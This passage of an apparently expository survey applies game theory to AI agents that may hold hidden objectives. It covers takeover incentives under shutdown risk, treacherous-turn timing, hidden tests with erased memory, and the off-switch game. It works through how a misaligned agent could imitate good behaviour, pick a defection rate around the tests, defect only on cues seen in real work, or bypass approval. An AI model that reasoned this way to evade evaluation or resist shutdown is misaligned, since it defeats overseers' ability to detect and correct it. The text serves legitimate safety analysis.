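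*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a fixed reward at every step but may be shut down at any of them. The system can remove that threat for good by taking control, but it incurs a one-off penalty for doing so. In the paper's example, the system values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step. Staying cooperative is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and taking control is worth 99 minus the penalty. The system would therefore take control unless the penalty exceeded about 49 steps' reward.

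Nothing in this model grows, so the system acts at once or never. Saklakov also assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which removes the main reason for a weak system to wait. The model therefore addresses whether a system would turn on its principal, but is little help in predicting when. His numbers give an s of about 0.98 in the timing rule. At that value, a system would wait for any gain growing by more than about 2% a step.

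He also argues that no stable peace is possible if the system loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because people would see this and shut it down first. This argument requires each side to know the other's incentives, but the company doesn't know the system's incentives when its objective is hidden.

Spies are a closer match in some ways. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, model double agents whom two rival intelligence agencies have each coerced into service. They find that the arrangement can exist but can't last, because both agencies keep updating their beliefs, cooperation unravels as the end approaches, and the risk to the agent's survival compounds. An AI agent also faces the unravelling and the compounding risk. Whether beliefs about it change depends on how good an imitator it is, since they stay fixed if γ is 1.

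There is a little experimental evidence. The TrojAI evaluation team trained agents by trial and error in simple environments where the rewards favoured a treacherous turn. No agent developed one on its own, although the team could easily build the behaviour in. This is mildly reassuring about small agents that learn by trial and error, because they would have to stumble on the strategy before training could reward it. It seems much weaker evidence about language models, which could work out the strategy by reasoning or pick it up from their training text.

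### Ways the imitation can fail

All of this assumes that the agent is patient, expects to stay in place and doesn't make mistakes. Each assumption is open to doubt, and if any one is false, the record becomes informative again.

The agent may be impatient. If the agent above (a = 1.5, s = 0.8) values next round's gains at only 80% of this round's, its effective s is 0.64. The product as then falls to 0.96, and the agent defects immediately. Its γ is 0, so one clean review that the company has checked rules it out. An agent whose objective concerns only the current review has no reason to wait.

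*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies impatience in a related setting. An agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, and before each task it reports how confident it is of succeeding. Some agents report honestly, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees. In the two-round version, a strategic agent that cares little enough about the second round always does best to exaggerate its confidence.

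They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When its reputation was fragile, it responded to impatience much as the theory predicts, but it responded the same way when its reputation was secure and it had less to lose. The researchers supplied the incentives, so the experiment doesn't show how patient a system with its own hidden objective would be. It does suggest that current models may misjudge what their reputation is worth, which would make their imitation imperfect.

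The agent may also expect its developer to retrain or replace it, which lowers s. With a = 1.5, the agent stops waiting once s drops below 67%. The company can lower s by replacing agents frequently, which would push misaligned agents into revealing themselves while the stakes are still small. But if the objective survives retraining, or the replacement has the same one, the agent loses little by being replaced and its effective s stays close to 1. The prospect of early replacement may also provoke agents that would otherwise have stayed quiet. In Saklakov's model, the risk of shutdown is the system's only reason to take control, so it never does so when that risk is zero.

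Finally, a misaligned agent may slip. If it gives itself away on 1% of reviews, γ is 0.99, and 239 checked reviews without a slip lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 1%. This assumes the company can recognise a slip. If slips look just like ordinary errors, which every reviewer makes 3% of the time, misaligned agents approve a bad change about 4% of the time and aligned ones 3%. One bad approval then raises the probability of misalignment only from 10% to about 13%. Telling the two error rates apart well enough to get down to 1% would typically take about 1,700 checked reviews.

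Arghal and colleagues use the same ambiguity to prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and a strategic agent could exaggerate without risk. The agent also has some control over which tasks go on its record. The user sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence to avoid being given the task. In equilibrium, this happens only when the user already thinks that most agents are dishonest. A code reviewer that could decline difficult changes might have the same option, and the company would then need to look at the changes it declined as well as those it approved.

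## Can tests that look like real work expose a misaligned AI?

A misaligned agent that recognises a test can pass it without giving anything up. If it can't tell tests from real work, behaving well carries a risk, since any task it does honestly might have been its one real opportunity to misbehave. In a model Chen and colleagues build on this idea, a company gives an agent practice tasks that look exactly like the real one, erases its memory after each, and then decides whether to deploy it, which here means giving it the real task.

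Erasing memory is easier with software than with people. The company can reset the system after each test, or run identical copies side by side. In game theory, a player has imperfect recall when it has lost information it once had. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that this assumption makes sense for an AI when somebody makes it forget on purpose, though it otherwise seems odd because an AI doesn't have to forget anything.

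The agent knows the rules, including how many tests there are. It doesn't know whether the current task is a test or what it did on earlier tasks, so it cannot behave differently in tests and in real work. It can only choose γ, the probability of choosing good, which is the same on every task.

| | Company | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on the real task | G | G | −1 |
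| Bad on the real task | −1 | −1 | R |
| Agent not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G is the company's benefit from good work relative to the harm from bad work. R is the misaligned agent's gain from defecting relative to what it loses by doing the real task honestly. Neither side gains or loses anything from the tests. Unlike in the inspection game, the company cannot punish the agent and can only refuse to deploy it. Chen and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do honest work.

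### Deploying without tests

With no tests, a misaligned agent knows that its task is real and chooses bad. The company gets G with probability 1 − m and loses 1 with probability m, so deployment pays only if

$$(1-m)G - m > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m < \frac{G}{1+G}$$

Suppose G is 0.1, meaning the harm from a bad review is ten times the benefit of a good one. The threshold is then 9.1%. If m is 10%, deploying is worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the company should not deploy the agent.

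### How a misaligned agent responds to hidden tests

Now the company runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it chooses good in all of them. An aligned agent always passes. A misaligned one passes with probability γᴺ, and its average payoff from the real task is then (1 − γ)R − γ, or R − (R + 1)γ. Overall it expects

$$\gamma^N\,[R-(R+1)\gamma]$$

If it always chooses bad, it never passes and gets 0. If it always chooses good, it passes and then has to do honest work, for a payoff of −1. Something in between is better than either. Raising γ slightly improves the chance of passing but reduces the payoff after passing, and at the best γ the two effects cancel:

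$$N\gamma^{N-1}[R-(R+1)\gamma] = (R+1)\gamma^N \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma^* = \frac{N}{N+1}\times\frac{R}{R+1}$$

The second factor is the largest share of cases in which the agent would accept behaving well, even if it were sure to be deployed. With R = 9 this share is 90%, because gaining 9 in 10% of cases exactly offsets losing 1 in the other 90%. The first factor is one half with one test and approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

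With R = 9 and ten tests, γ is 10/11 × 9/10, or about 82%. A misaligned agent passes all ten tests only 13% of the time, so by Bayes' rule a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 1.5%. A misaligned agent that passes will still choose good on the real task 82% of the time. A deployed agent therefore defects with a probability of about 0.27%, and the arrangement is worth about 0.089 to the company.

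| Tests | Misaligned agent chooses good (γ) | Misaligned agent passes | Posterior after passing | Deployed agent defects | Value to company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | always | 10% | 10% | −0.010 |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.067 |
| 3 | 68% | 31% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.082 |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.27% | 0.089 |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% | 0.18% | 0.02% | 0.090 |

Chen and colleagues call the two benefits screening and disciplining. Tests screen when they lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves before deployment, and discipline when they make even an undetected misaligned agent behave well much of the time. Disciplining makes screening harder, because an agent that behaves better on each test is harder to catch on any one of them. Even so, Chen and colleagues prove that a misaligned agent's overall chance of passing always falls as the number of tests, N, rises.

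In this model, testing doesn't reduce the company's payoff. If each test reduced it by 0.001, a hundredth of what good work is worth, the company in the example would stop after five tests. Models that include such a reduction go back to the simulation games that Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2023, in which one player can run a copy of another before deciding how to deal with it.

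### When a misaligned agent is worth deploying

The company breaks even on an agent it knows to be misaligned if the agent chooses good with probability 1/(G + 1), which is 90.9% when G = 0.1. A misaligned agent will accept a probability of at most R/(R + 1), which is 90% when R = 9. No probability suits both, so the company does best to keep misaligned agents out. A probability that suits both exists only if R is greater than 1/G, which is 10 here.

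Suppose R is 19, so that a misaligned agent is willing to choose good up to 95% of the time. Instead of requiring a clean record, the company can set a pass mark just below 95%. With very many tests, an agent that behaves slightly better than the mark requires will almost certainly pass, and one that behaves slightly worse will almost certainly fail, so a misaligned agent aims just above the mark. The value to the company approaches 0.0945, more than the 0.09 it would get if it could see every agent's type and turn the misaligned ones away.

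The company can profitably employ only the misaligned agent with more to gain from defecting, because that agent will do more honest work for the chance to defect. The policy with the highest expected value isn't the safest. With the pass mark, a deployed agent defects about 0.5% of the time (5% of 10%), while requiring a clean record in enough tests would bring the rate close to zero.

### When the agent wants the job anyway

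The screening results depend heavily on the assumption that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do the real task honestly. The following table shows how the results change with the agent's payoff from doing that task honestly, when R is 9 and the company requires the agent to pass all ten tests.

| Payoff from honest work | Misaligned agent passes | Posterior after passing | Deployed agent defects |
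|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 1.5% | 0.27% |
| 0 | 39% | 4.1% | 0.37% |
| +1 | always | 10% | never |

In the last row, the agent values being deployed so much that eight tests are enough to make it behave perfectly in both the tests and the real task. The company learns nothing about the agent's type, but it doesn't need to.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through an example that matches the middle row. A company runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If misaligned assistants wrote insecure code 1% of the time, a clean record would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead picks the rate that serves it best, it writes insecure code in about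 one in 1,000 tasks and passes all the tests 37% of the time. A clean record then leaves about a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and a misaligned assistant that passes introduces an average of ten vulnerabilities over the 10,000 uses.

The same clean record supports both figures. Which one applies depends on whether the assistant chose its defection rate with the tests in mind. Running 2,000 tests would halve the number of vulnerabilities but would still let 37% of misaligned assistants through.

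### Commitment and memory

Suppose the company cannot commit to its rule and instead does whatever looks best after the tests. With R = 9 and ten tests, this makes no difference. After a clean record, deployment is worth 0.097. After a single failure, the company knows that the agent is misaligned, and deployment is worth −0.1 because the agent would choose good only 82% of the time. The company therefore wants to follow its rule, and the agent has reason to believe that it will.

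The pass mark for R = 19 is more fragile because the company would want to deploy a misaligned agent that chose good 95% of the time, whatever its test results. An agent that anticipated this would ignore the tests and always choose bad. In equilibrium, it chooses good 90.9% of the time, just often enough for the company to break even by deploying it. By Chen and colleagues' formula, 23 tests are enough to reach this point. The company then gets a value of 0.09, the same as from perfect screening, but loses the extra benefit of disciplining.

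If the company cannot erase the agent's memory, it can create uncertainty by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose it commits to an equal chance of every number from zero to ten. The misaligned agent does best to defect on its first task, which is real one time in eleven and otherwise a test, in which case the company catches it at once. Random testing is worth 0.081 to the company, not much less than ten tests with erased memory. But one time in eleven the company has to deploy an agent it has never tested, which it would rather not do when m is 10%.

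Chen and colleagues conclude that tests are worthless without either commitment or erased memory. They argue by backward induction, as in the chain-store puzzle. If there can be at most ten tests, an agent that remembers ten knows that the eleventh task is real, and a misaligned one will defect. The company will deploy at that stage only if it puts the probability that the agent is misaligned below 9.1%. They argue that this probability is still 10% after a clean record, because a misaligned agent would have behaved perfectly so far. The company therefore won't deploy after ten tests, which makes the tenth task the last one that could be real. The same reasoning then rules out deployment at the tenth task, the ninth and so on back to the first.

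The claim that a clean record leaves the posterior at 10% seems too strong, because an agent that can't tell whether its first task is a test can't count on a later chance and may defect straight away. Suppose the company can run at most one test. If the misaligned agent always behaved well on its first task, the company could skip the test and get good work from it. If it always defected, one test would expose it. In equilibrium, the agent behaves well on its first task about 48% of the time and the company tests first about 53% of the time. The value to the company is then about 0.042, compared with 0.067 for one test with erased memory. So long as the agent can't recognise a test, memory appears to make testing less valuable but not worthless. The paper is a 2024 working paper, and this result may need an extra assumption.

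### Reasoning without knowing where you are

So far the agent has picked γ in advance, as if writing instructions for all its copies. It is less obvious what the agent should think when a task arrives. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein raised this problem in 1997 with the paradox of the absentminded driver, who has to take the second exit but, when he reaches an exit, cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

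With R = 9 and one test, the agent's best plan is to choose good 45% of the time. Over 100 runs of this plan, it would face 100 tests but only 45 real tasks on average, so an agent facing a task could reasonably think the task is 69% likely to be a test. Philosophers dispute this way of counting in the closely related Sleeping Beauty problem. If the agent holds that belief fixed, the best plan for all its tasks is now to choose good 22.5% of the time. It therefore wants to abandon its original plan, even though it has learnt nothing it did not expect to learn.

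In Piccione and Rubinstein's solution, the agent considers changing only its present choice and takes its behaviour on every other task as given. Good and bad behaviour are then worth exactly the same to the agent, so it has no reason to depart from 45%. Chen and colleagues assume an agent that reasons consistently in a way like this. An agent that moved to 22.5% would pass the single test half as often, so the company might prefer one that reasons inconsistently. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could build such an agent.

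The agent randomises for a different reason here than in the inspection game. Here the company's policy is fixed, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent with a perfect memory never strictly needs to randomise against a fixed policy. The forgetful agent does need to, because otherwise it can only do the same thing on every task.

The agent also has to find the best γ, which may be hard if there are many kinds of task. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several test scenarios and several rounds of real work. An agent might then behave perfectly in one kind of task to keep its chance of defecting in another, like the reviewer in the earlier example, which was honest on routine code while it waited for a critical system. No known method finds the best plan for every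 large problem of this kind in reasonable time. But on the testing problems small enough to solve exactly, simple methods that improve a plan step by step also found the best one. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a capable agent would get close to the best plan, at least in simple cases.

### Cues that appear only in real work

A test can perfectly copy most real tasks and still leave out a detail that appears in others. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges several months after a software update, when testing was presumably over. In code review, the missing detail might be the name of a customer who signed up after the company wrote its tests.

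Suppose 20% of real tasks carry a cue that never appears in a test. A misaligned agent that sees the cue knows that the task is real and chooses bad. Without the cue, it still has to choose a γ. It now does the real task honestly with probability 0.8γ instead of γ, so its expected payoff and best choice are

$$\gamma^N\,[R-0.8(R+1)\gamma], \qquad \gamma^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{N}{N+1}\times\frac{R}{R+1}\times\frac{1}{0.8}\right)$$

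With R = 9 and ten tests, the product is 1.02, so γ is 1 and the agent behaves perfectly until it sees the cue. It always passes, so the posterior stays at 10%. A deployed agent then defects with probability 2% (20% of 10%), over seven times as often as without the cue.

Adding tests does not help and can make the agent harder to catch. A misaligned agent passes a single test 56% of the time, three tests 60% of the time, and eight or more every time. The extra tests lead it to stop defecting on anything that could be a test and wait for the cue instead.

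The tests are still useful because they limit defection to the 20% of real tasks with the cue. An untested agent would defect on every real task, which would make deployment worth −0.01 instead of 0.078. But the company would be wrong to treat the clean record as evidence of alignment and, for example, move the reviewer to work where the cue is more common.

In Chen and colleagues' analysis, near-perfect screening becomes impossible once the cue's frequency reaches 1/(R + 1), which is 10% here. If only 5% of real tasks carried the cue, ten tests would let through 22% of misaligned agents instead of 13%, but adding more tests would still bring that share down towards zero. The limit is lower for agents with more to gain, falling to 1% when R = 99.

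Cues that appear only in tests weaken testing much less than cues that appear only in live work. If the agent recognises half of the tests and behaves well in them, the other half can still expose it, so twenty of these tests catch it about as often as ten that it can't recognise. More generally, Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned agent as long as every cue appears in tests at some minimum rate. A company worried about its tests might therefore do better to add details from live work, such as customer names, than to write more tests of the same kind. A later section covers experiments on how often current models can tell that they are in a test.

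### Which tasks the scheme suits

Chen and colleagues set three conditions on the tasks. The company must be able to simulate the task convincingly, the agent's actions must have real consequences only after deployment, and the company must be able to tell good work from bad in the tests. Code review meets the first two fairly well, since a company has plenty of old changes to reuse and doesn't have to ship anything the agent approves in a test. A long project with outside negotiations would be much harder to simulate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks are often the hardest to simulate and to grade.

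Grading may be the weakest point for code review. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to their model, in which the agent serves its own objective as far as it can without any risk of detection. A misaligned agent always prefers this to honest work, and no number of tests reveals it because the graders can't tell the two apart. If the engineers who grade the tests would miss a subtle flaw, the tests measure only how often the agent approves obvious ones. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small.

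The model also ends when an agent fails. In practice the company would probably ask the developer for another, and Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it expects a successor with similar preferences. Choosing bad more often would make it easier to catch, but the replacement could have the same objective, and a value of m based on the first agent would be too low for the second.

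They also raise the concern that repeatedly running AI systems with altered memories may be unethical if those systems turn out to have welfare. They leave that question open.

For tasks that fail these conditions, a company could limit what a misaligned agent can do instead of trying to identify it. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models this approach with a designer who doesn't know whether an AI adviser wants to help or to hurt. The designer chooses what information to give the adviser and how much discretion to allow it, so that even a hostile one can do only limited damage.

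## When is delegation worthwhile despite doubt about the AI's objective?

A company may still benefit from using an AI agent even if it cannot rule out a hidden objective. People let financial advisers manage their savings, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more than they do. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much freedom a principal should give such an agent. In the standard version, the principal cannot pay the agent for good behaviour (the next section adds payments) and can only choose which decisions to allow.

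### Limits on what the agent may choose

Bengt Holmstrom introduced the delegation problem in 1977 and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal fixes a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who knows something the principal doesn't, picks the one it likes best.

Suppose the company also lets its reviewer decide how many hours of testing each change gets. Each change needs between 10 and 20 hours, with every value equally likely, and only the reviewer can tell how many. The reviewer cares too little about engineers' time, so it always wants a few hours more than necessary. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the hours a change gets and the hours it needs. The table shows the average loss per change.

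| Extra hours the reviewer wants | Company always picks 15 | Company asks, then decides | Reviewer decides freely | Reviewer decides, up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 (cap of 19) |
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 (cap of 18) |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 (cap of 17) |

The closer the reviewer's preferences are to the company's, the higher the best cap and the more discretion the company should give. With a bias of 3 hours, the company would rather pick 15 every time than give the reviewer complete freedom, but a cap makes delegation worthwhile. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, worked out the best permitted set for a much wider range of preferences. They found that when the two sides' preferences are similar enough, the best set is a single unbroken range, as it is here.

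The column for asking first is based on a 2002 comparison by the economist Wouter Dessein. A company that keeps the decision has to discount what a biased reviewer tells it. With a bias of 1 hour, the reviewer can credibly convey only whether a change needs more or less than 13 hours. With a bias of 3 hours, it can't credibly convey anything. Dessein concluded that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the bias is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

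All of this assumes the company knows the bias. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, looked for rules that work well even under the worst preferences the agent might have. His solution needs several decisions at once. If the reviewer must divide exactly 150 hours among ten changes, it cannot add hours overall, and its best division is the same whether it wants 1 extra hour per change or 5. The average loss is 0.83 per change, slightly less than under the best cap for a reviewer with a known bias of 1 hour. The remaining loss comes from batches that need more or less than 150 hours in total.

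Frankel calls this aligned delegation, because every type of agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences. The right rule depends on what the principal knows. If a teacher might be too harsh or too lenient, a school could require an average grade of 3.0. But a teacher who preferred to give everyone a B would satisfy that rule without showing which students did better. A strict curve, such as one that gives an A to the top 10%, fixes the share of students who get each grade, so the teacher decides only how to rank the students. It works for any teacher who wants better students to get higher grades.

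That last condition may not hold when the agent is an AI with a hidden objective. A reviewer that wanted certain flaws to ship might give the least testing to the changes that need the most. If it reversed the differences between changes in this way, the average loss under the 150-hour budget would be about 31, nearly four times the loss from giving every change 15 hours. Frankel's rules, which protect against an agent that wants too much or too little of something, don't protect against this kind of reversal.

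The company could try to learn the reviewer's preferences first. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) describes this as demanding because it takes repeated observations of the same decision problem. A patient misaligned agent would also have reason to distort what the company observes.

### Accuracy, values and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates three things a principal may be unsure of: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems and options available to it.

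If the principal and the agent share the same values and face the same problems, only accuracy matters. The principal should then be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent, a result that Herrmann and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and others. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any value t, if she learnt that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she would also expect it to be at least t. This condition is so demanding that a reviewer that is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure fails it, even if the reviewer is far more accurate than the company's engineers.

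Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify, as their rain example shows. A principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%. Delegating can't hurt her, because at prices between 0.4 and 0.6 the agent buys the bet only when it is going to rain, and at any other price it does what she would have done anyway. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her on average, while deciding for herself is worth nothing.

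She and the agent still disagree about some bets. At a price of 0.9, if she learnt that the agent's estimate was 60%, she would want to buy and the agent would refuse. This doesn't matter for an ordinary bet on rain, because she would also refuse it without knowing the agent's estimate. But if the 0.9 bet is cancelled unless the agent's estimate is 60%, she would gain 0.1 half the time by buying it, and the agent would turn it down. Adding this one bet is enough to make delegating every decision a mistake.

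Herrmann and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents whose values, as well as beliefs, may differ from the principal's. If the principal is willing to delegate every decision, the agent must share every preference between actions that she would have after learning its beliefs and values. The proof takes any disagreement and constructs a decision in which it matters, by offering the two disputed actions in the case where they disagree and making the choice irrelevant in every other case. This requires a set of possible actions rich enough to construct such a decision, and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values.

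The theorem mostly rules out delegating everything, which few principals want to do and nobody does with a human employee. A reviewer that secretly favours one supplier's software could be safe on every project that doesn't use that supplier. The theorem is more relevant to a general-purpose AI agent, because each new permission adds decisions in which a disagreement might matter.

For a single task, the company can weigh the AI reviewer's accuracy directly against the probability m that it is misaligned. If the company's engineers miss 30% of flaws, and the AI misses 10% by accident but lets every flaw through when misaligned, the AI's expected miss rate is 10% plus 90% of m. This is less than 30% as long as m is below 22%. On code where a flaw let through on purpose does four times the damage of an accidental one, m has to be below 5.6%. Like the threshold for untested deployment in the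 previous section, these thresholds depend on the payoffs, not on the agent's type, so the same reviewer with the same m can be worth using on one project and not on another.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that the principal never loses from a more aligned agent but can lose from a better-informed one if their values differ. Suppose a company delegates the approval of changes to an AI reviewer. 20% of changes are safe, and the company gains 1 from approving a safe change and loses 1 from approving an unsafe one. The reviewer is too lenient and approves anything with more than a 25% chance of being safe. If it can't tell changes apart, it rejects them all, as the company would. If it can sort them into two equal groups, one where each change has a 40% chance of being safe and one where none are safe, it approves the first group,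 and the company loses an average of 0.1 per change reviewed.

Delegating to a misaligned agent can be worthwhile if the agent has options the principal lacks. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and open boxes with random contents, but Bob can also open two good boxes that Alice can't. The average value of a box is 0.67 for Alice and 1.9 for Bob, so even if Bob kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would average 0.9 by delegating, more than she would get on her own. But access to more options can also make misalignment more harmful, because the agent might find options much worse than any the principal could have chosen.

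Herrmann and colleagues also simulate a principal that learns by trial and error whether to delegate, and in their preliminary runs it tends to settle on the better option. They recommend learning this way only when the stakes are low. Their simulated agents follow the same rule throughout, unlike a misaligned agent that waits for a bigger opportunity.

### Capping the damage

A principal can limit how much harm a misaligned agent could do, instead of asking how likely the agent is to be misaligned. *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, gives the example of a hospital whose records show that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. With no further information, treating everyone would average −0.2 per patient, so the hospital treats nobody and gets 0.

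The hospital now gives an AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The hospital doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so it asks the AI and treats any group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. At best, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and an aligned AI reports this, for a payoff of +0.4.

A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and gets a payoff of −0.6.

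The hospital can limit this damage by choosing an attribute that few patients have. Suppose 10% have it. To get the other 90% treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, but the records show that only 40% do. The AI can therefore mislead the hospital only about the 10% with the attribute. The same reasoning works for any group smaller than 20%. At 20%, half of the remaining patients make up 40% of the total, so the AI's false claim would match the records.

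Fudenberg and Liang use "distrust point" for giving the AI no attribute, "hedge point" for marking just under 20% of patients, and "trust point" for marking 40%. If the hospital has a value for m, it can also calculate an average.

| Choice | Misaligned AI, at worst | Aligned AI, at best | Average | m = 10% | m = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4m | 0.16 | 0.04 |
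| Trust | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 − m | 0.30 | 0 |

Trust has the highest average when m is below 33%, hedging when m is between 33% and 50%, and distrust when m is above 50%. The hospital therefore needs only a rough estimate of m to choose among them. The limits on the damage hold for any value of m.

The averages in the table are less reliable than the limits because they combine the best case for an aligned AI with the worst case for a misaligned one. If the attribute had nothing to do with need, the hospital would gain nothing from an aligned AI but would still lose 0.12 if a misaligned one told the same lie about the 60% group, so trusting the AI would be a mistake at any m above zero.

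Sometimes the hospital knows a little about how informative an attribute could be. Fudenberg and Liang find that if at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately worried hospital should then choose an attribute that could prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove that a patient doesn't. With such an attribute, even the patients whom a misaligned AI picks out for harm include some who benefit. If 25% of patients need treatment, choosing this kind of attribute raises the highest m at which the AI is worth using from 50% to 67%.

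The method requires accurate records, an AI that can affect patients only through its report, and a hospital that controls what the AI sees. That control is harder in code review because the reviewer has to read the code. The company could get a similar effect by making the reviewer's decision final on only a small share of changes.

### An agent that accepts being switched off

In the models discussed so far, the agent's objective is fixed and the principal must work around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of objective would make an agent accept correction. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

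Suppose an AI agent is considering a software update that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth 4 to the company and a 30% chance of being worth −6. Installing the update without asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent instead waits for the company to approve the update or switch the agent off, and the company always decides correctly, only a good update is installed, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. Waiting is worth 1.8 more than installing without asking because the agent learns something about its own goal from the company's decision.

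This gain shrinks if the company makes mistakes. If the company decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so the agent waits only if e is below 39%. An agent that was 95% sure that the update was good would wait only if e were below about 7%, and one that was completely sure would not wait if the company made any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Making an agent less sure of itself than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches a similar balance in a version that uses Harsanyi's lottery over types.

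The incentive to wait can disappear if the agent has a fixed objective that differs from the company's. Suppose it values installing the update at 4, whatever the company thinks. The agent then learns nothing about its own objective from the company's decision, and waiting only adds the risk of being switched off. If the company would approve the update 70% of the time, waiting is worth 70% of 4, or 2.8, while acting at once is worth 4. The agent might still wait if bypassing the company were difficult or reduced its payoff, but the game itself gives it no reason to.

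The off-switch game is more useful to developers than to a company deciding whether to trust a finished system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent has no inherent conflict with the human, which amounts to setting m to zero. If training might have produced a different objective, the company still has to estimate m or limit the damage.

Even an agent that shares the company's goals may bypass the company. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the AI different private information. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is written for old or new computers, and the human knows which kind of computer she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the files alone is worth 0.

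| Human's computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the human learns nothing from the request. Her best policy is to refuse if her computer is old and agree if it is new, which gives an average payoff of 1. She and the AI do better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any request concerns new code and refuses it if her computer is old, which raises the average to 1.75. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2.

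Partly closing the information gap between the human and the AI can make the AI ask the human less often. In a variant with three versions of the computer's operating system, the AI always asks when the human knows only roughly which version she has. When she knows exactly, the best plan has the AI run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also found cases where letting the AI send one more message made it ask less often. An agent's skipping an approval step is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden objective than it looks, unless the company had told the agent always to ask.

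Other versions change what the human can say. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the human sends an explicit shutdown instruction along with her preferences, and the agent can block the instruction or cause its own shutdown. A safe agent should do neither and should keep working properly the rest of the time.

### Estimating a probability or bounding a loss

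To work with probabilities, the company needs a value for m, a prediction of what a misaligned agent would do in this task, and a measure of how well the work would go without the agent. The prediction is easy to overlook. In the example of the engineers who miss 30% of flaws, the 22% threshold assumed that a misaligned reviewer lets everything through. The threshold would be different if the reviewer were more selective.

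The company can bound its loss without knowing m, but only if it knows everything the agent could do. If the hospital's AI could also edit the patient records, the limit of −0.2 at the hedge point would no longer hold. Principals seem more likely to overlook such actions when an agent is more capable, because they understand less well what it can do. The company would also have to revise its bound each time it gave the agent a new tool.

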